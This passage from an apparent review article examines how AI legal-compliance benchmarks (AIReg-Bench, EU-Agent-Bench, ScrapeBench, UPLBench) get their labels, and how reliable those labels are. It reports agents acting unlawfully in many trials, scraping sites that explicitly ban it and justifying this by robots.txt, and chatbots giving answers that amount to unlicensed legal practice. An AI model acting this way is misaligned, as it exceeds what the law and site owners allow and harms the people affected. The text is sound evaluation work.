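The second row is the fair comparison for Gemini, whose rank correlation with the median was 0.856. That is higher than the row's estimate for a typical expert, but the estimate may be too low because it is calculated from alpha. Consistent differences in strictness between experts lower alpha but not a correlation. If the calculation starts from 0.786, the alpha without the two most biased experts, an expert's expected correlation with three others rises to 0.85, about the same as Gemini's.

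*AIReg-Bench* also tests substitution more directly, by setting each expert aside in turn and checking whether the model or that expert is closer to the other two. On 60 extracts scored by the same three experts, Gemini was an adequate substitute for all three, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two, and the other seven models for none. This is better evidence than the kappa that Gemini could have replaced one of the experts, though three experts are a very small sample of the profession.

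The violations, which another language model planted in the documents, may also have been easier for a model to spot than flaws in a real company's files. Some models were lenient. o3 mini gave a higher score than the median expert on 54% of extracts and a lower score on 2%. When the researchers told GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to be harsh, its average score moved closer to the experts', but it agreed with them less on individual extracts.

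A high score against the median also does not show that a model is calibrated, because no court or regulator has ruled on these fictional systems. If all three experts misread an article of the Act in the same way, a model that made the same error would score higher.

### Tests of AI agents that avoid panels

Three recent benchmarks test whether language models, or AI agents (models that act through software tools, for example by sending emails or collecting data), stay within the law. Each benchmark takes its labels from written legal sources or contracts instead of a panel's votes.

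| Benchmark | Source of the label | Main result | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EU-Agent-Bench* | A fixed rubric that cites EU law | Agents acted lawfully in 38% to 55% of trials | Open-ended conduct |
| *ScrapeBench* | Websites' own rules | Most agents obeyed an explicit ban less than 5% of the time | Websites with conditional rules |
| *UPLBench* | 65 decided court cases | 58% of chatbot answers crossed the line that courts had drawn | Conduct that courts have allowed |

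For *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 harmless-looking requests in areas such as data protection and consumer law, then used a model to expand them to 600. An agent could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully. The benchmark checks the settings the agent passes to its tools against a rubric. If the rubric forbade sharing health records, for instance, an agent that switched on an option to include them would fail.

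This makes scoring automatic and repeatable, but limits the test to choices the researchers could list in advance. They made the legal judgment once, when they wrote the rubric. A citation identifies the rule but doesn't show that other lawyers would classify the same action as a breach. Lichkovski and colleagues discarded trials in which the agent never used the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of trials in the worst category. An agent that declined to act because it saw the legal problem would therefore get no credit.

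*SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tests agents that are told to scrape websites, or collect their content automatically. A website counted as off limits if its terms of service or its robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated visitors, explicitly banned scraping. GPT-5.2 assigned the labels, and the researchers checked a 15% sample by hand, with a kappa of 0.91. That is higher than almost any agreement between legal experts on whether conduct is unlawful, partly because the question is only what a document says. The researchers also removed websites with conditional rules, which lawyers would be most likely to argue about.

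Even the remaining labels depend on a legal choice. Of the 1,626 websites that counted as off limits, 1,125 had a ban in one document but not the other. When agents that broke a ban gave a reason, it was usually that robots.txt allowed the visit. Imperial and colleagues treat this as a failure to interpret the rules, reasonably, since a permissive file doesn't cancel a contract. But the benchmark defines a ban in either document as enough, and a panel might have split over whether a ban in robots.txt alone binds anyone. The labels also don't establish whether scraping a site is lawful or unlawful. The researchers note that a website's silence does not make scraping presumptively lawful.

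Decided cases come closest to ground truth. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark UPLBench from 65 American decisions about people who practised law without a licence. They turned each victim's situation into a conversation with three requests for help, and used the judge's reasoning to write a rubric for each answer. They tested 23 models, including some from 2026.

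The courts had settled whether the original conduct was unlawful, but not whether a chatbot's new answer was the same kind of conduct. Two of the researchers labelled 102 answers separately and reached a kappa of 0.78. They had written the rubrics themselves, so other lawyers might agree less. A language model then labelled all 26,910 answers, although its kappa with the two researchers was only about 0.6. The overall figure of 58% is therefore less certain than one might expect from so many answers.

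The courts also found a violation in every one of these cases, so the rubrics draw on what judges condemned and not on similar help that they allowed. All the defendants were people or businesses. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer claims that ChatGPT practised law when it advised someone and drafted dozens of court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person. If the court agrees, the 58% would still measure how often chatbots do what the law forbids unlicensed people to do, but under that ruling the chatbots would not have broken the law.
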